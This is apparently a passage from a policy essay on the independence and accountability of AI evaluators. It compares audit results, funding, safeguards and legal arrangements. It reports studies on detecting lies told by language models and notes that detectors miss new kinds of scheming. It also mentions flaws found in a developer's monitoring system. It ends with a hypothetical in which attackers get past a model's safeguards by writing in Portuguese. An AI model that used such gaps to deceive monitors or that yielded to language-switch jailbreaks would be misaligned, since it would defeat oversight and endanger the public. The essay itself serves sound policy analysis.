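In the first, the auditor estimated how differently a simple model treated two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditor helped most, while seeing the model's internal workings helped little. That makes sense because unfair treatment shows up in a model's answers.

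In the next audit, the developer sometimes cheated by passing off a model's response to one question as its response to another. An auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at detecting this, however many questions it asked. Seeing the model's internal workings made the cheating much easier to spot.

The third audit tested how well an auditor could detect lies told by four large language models, using a score on which 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The auditor averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and access to that layer. Access to more layers added very little for most of the models.

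These results suggest that a developer wanting to protect its trade secrets could compromise by revealing one layer instead of all of them, or by offering many more queries. But the compromise fails when the evaluator needs to check the developer's honesty, which is when a developer with something to hide would most want to offer it.

The results on lying also come with a warning. With the most data and full access, the auditor scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. Extra data or access sometimes made it worse at recognising them. Evaluators who look for scheming have the same problem, because a model that really schemes may not behave like the examples. (Two of the three audits used tiny models that the researchers had built themselves, so the numbers can't tell a regulator how much access to require at OpenAI.)

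An evaluator also needs to control its resources. Adan and colleagues argue that independence requires freedom of judgement, the ability to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to go on testing. In their study of 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, data and model access never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and includes only well-documented projects, so this finding may not hold for evaluators elsewhere.

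The paper treats a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own money while it lasts. It treats computing credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. By that standard, METR was not fully independent when it used OpenAI's free credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Evaluators are very unlikely to match the developers' resources. In October 2024, METR announced about $17 million in philanthropic funding through the Audacious Project. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion the same month, nearly 400 times as much. Those figures are two years old, but the gap is unlikely to have closed. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo is sending six to OpenAI, which employs thousands. Governments can provide more. The UK's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The PCAOB, which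 only checks auditors, had a budget of about $400 million that year.

### What would each safeguard fix?

No one has tested a safeguard for AI evaluators as rigorously as Duflo and colleagues tested theirs in Gujarat, so the case for each safeguard rests on experience in other industries and on the failures of 2026.

Pooled funding would stop an evaluator from depending on the company it judges. Listed companies and brokers already pay a compulsory fee that covers the PCAOB's budget. A legislature could charge frontier developers a similar levy and have an independent body distribute it. Besides the Gujarat results, Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed most where the company-paid agency had more business at stake. The largest developers would barely notice a levy. The greater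 risk is that whoever controls the fund could reward friendly evaluators, as a developer can now.

Pooled money does little good if the developer still picks the evaluator. If an agency assigned one instead, developers could not shop for leniency. Gujarat could draw lots among dozens of audit firms, but only a few organisations can test a frontier model, and some of them specialise in biology or interpretability. An agency could choose an evaluator qualified in the subject and keep it in place for several years, because learning how a developer works takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in financial auditing for that reason. Developers would reasonably worry about admitting people they had not vetted, so they could keep the right to reject an individual on security grounds, as long as they gave the agency their reasons.

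An inspector of evaluators would check whether evaluations were competent, which nobody does now. Brundage and colleagues' "auditor of auditors" follows the PCAOB model. The evidence for this safeguard is good because it comes from both the PCAOB studies and the repeat checks in Gujarat. The safeguard would be expensive, though, because the inspector would need the same scarce specialists as the evaluators and access to the same secrets. The inspector could begin by reading evaluators' working papers and rerunning a random sample of their tests.

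A duty to report danger to a regulator would stop evaluators and developers from keeping serious findings between themselves. Its effect would depend heavily on how the law defines danger. California already requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the Hugging Face attack did not trigger that duty, according to Goyal and colleagues, because the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk outside a test. Evaluators may also hesitate to report if they fear losing access. Since the mid-1990s, American accountants have had a similar duty to alert the SEC if a client's board ignores serious lawbreaking, but they sent only a few dozen such reports in the first several years. A short deadline and a penalty for failing to report would help, though they would also lead to some false alarms.

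Protecting employees who speak to evaluators would help evaluators learn what the developer has not chosen to show them. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found that employees had exposed 17% of the frauds they studied at large American companies, and auditors 10%. California protects some AI employees who report grave dangers to officials or to managers with the power to act. That protection does not clearly extend to conversations with outside evaluators, and two of the dismissed OpenAI researchers believe they lost their jobs because of such a conversation. A law could protect these conversations and forbid the evaluator to pass on trade secrets. It would cost little, but developers would have less control over sensitive information.

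The easiest safeguard to adopt is requiring evaluators to disclose what they could not examine, as some already do. This makes it harder for a developer to present a narrow test as a general clearance, though there is little direct evidence about its effects. Aobdia's finding about accountants' warnings suggests that an evaluator could list everything it skipped and use the list as an excuse. An inspector would therefore need to check whether the evaluator tried to get access and made good use of the access it had.

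All these measures produce better information, but regulators may still ignore it. Before the experiment in Gujarat, manufacturers tried to get the audit scheme scrapped because the regulator ignored the reports. The state's High Court kept the scheme in 2010 and ordered the regulator to take "all necessary follow up steps", according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016). An equivalent rule for AI would require a named official to answer each serious finding by a deadline, by ordering a remedy or publishing reasons for not doing so. The official would need enough expert staff to tell serious findings from weak ones, and would sometimes delay a model that turned out to be safe.

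Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to punish them, so the duty to act on an evaluator's findings deserves at least as much attention as the evaluator's independence. Developers and lawmakers spent much of 2026 negotiating over access and publication, and much less time deciding who must act.

### Capture, and audits without remedies

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, has warned that companies could capture their auditors and that audits could leave people without a remedy. Preventing capture would not ensure a remedy, because an honest auditor can still produce a report that nobody acts on.

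Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff for months can be captured without being bribed. They may come to share the staff's assumptions, hope to work for the company, or soften a sentence to keep their access. Psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's affairs cannot be impartial even when they try. The Gujarat results partly answer this, because the same audit firms became more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant. Embedded evaluators spend much longer with the people they judge, so capture may be harder to prevent.

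Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and inspectors in either direction. Cooling-off periods would be hard on a field with so few experts. They would also do little to reduce an organisation's dependence on a developer whose goodwill it needs to survive, so its source of funding matters more.

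Audits can prompt repairs without compulsion, which is one reply to the warning about remedies. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood found in its monitoring system. Audits can also lead to consequences outside the courts. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require companies that sell AI to the state to undergo audits, and insurers to fund work on audit quality. After a bad report, an insurer could raise its premiums, and a public hospital could buy another model.

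These replies show that audits can be useful before a full system of penalties exists, but they don't resolve the complaint made on behalf of people already harmed. A higher insurance premium doesn't compensate them, and patching a vulnerability only prevents future harm. They still need someone who will hear their claims and has the money to pay them.

### One missed flaw under four arrangements

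Suppose an evaluator must test whether a new model's safeguards would stop it from helping attackers disrupt water-treatment plants. The evaluator has all the access it needs, but it tests only in English and reports that the safeguards work. Two months after the model's release, attackers get around the safeguards by writing in Portuguese. They shut down a plant in Brazil, and 40 people fall ill. Unlike the evaluator in the hospital case, this one cannot blame its mistake on a redaction or a lack of access.

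| | Who must explain the mistake, and to whom? | What can happen to the evaluator? | What can happen to the developer or the model? | What can the people who fell ill do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contract | The evaluator, to the developer, as far as their contract requires | It may lose the contract and its reputation | The developer decides, unless officials act under general law | Sue the developer or the evaluator under ordinary law |
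| Illinois-style audit | The auditor, to the developer; the developer, to the Attorney General if it broke its own framework | It may lose the client, but has no licence to lose | The Attorney General can seek civil penalties | Sue under ordinary law; the Act gives them no claim |
| EU-appointed expert | The expert, to the European Commission; the Commission, to the European Parliament | The Commission can stop using it and enforce its contract | The Commission can order a fix, restrict the model or recall it | Sue the developer; a claim against the EU would need a serious breach of a rule that protects them |
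| Authorised coalition | The inspectors, to the coalition's members; the coalition, to its authoriser if the mandate requires reports | The members can replace it | It depends on the mandate and on the developer's home government | Sue the developer; claim from the coalition only if it set up a fund |

Under the voluntary contract, the evaluator might well publish a frank account of its mistake, but only a court or an investigator could make it do so. The developer would also have a reason to keep quiet, because it chose the evaluator and perhaps approved the test plan.

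The result in Illinois would depend on what the developer had promised. If its framework committed it to testing safeguards in several languages, the auditor missed a broken promise and the Attorney General would have a case against the developer. If the framework didn't mention languages, the auditor may have done what the law required. Under the Act, nobody would then be at fault for the flaw, even though 40 people were ill.

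The European arrangement has the clearest line of responsibility, because the Commission both chooses the expert and acts on the findings. But the Commission would also have to judge its own choice. Members of the European Parliament could question it about that choice, but they could not order it to compensate anyone in Brazil.

No coalition has this authority yet, so the coalition row in the table depends on assumptions. If Brazil were not a member, it would have a right to question the inspectors only if the mandate gave it one. If the UN Security Council had authorised the coalition without an end date, a permanent member that hosted the developer could use the reverse veto to block a demand for better testing.

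Two of the safeguards could have helped before anyone fell ill, under any of the four arrangements. If the evaluator had been required to state that it tested only in English, the plant's operators and the developer's customers in Brazil would have known that the result might not apply to them. If a second team had repeated a random fifth of the tests in other languages, it might have found the flaw while the developer could still fix it.
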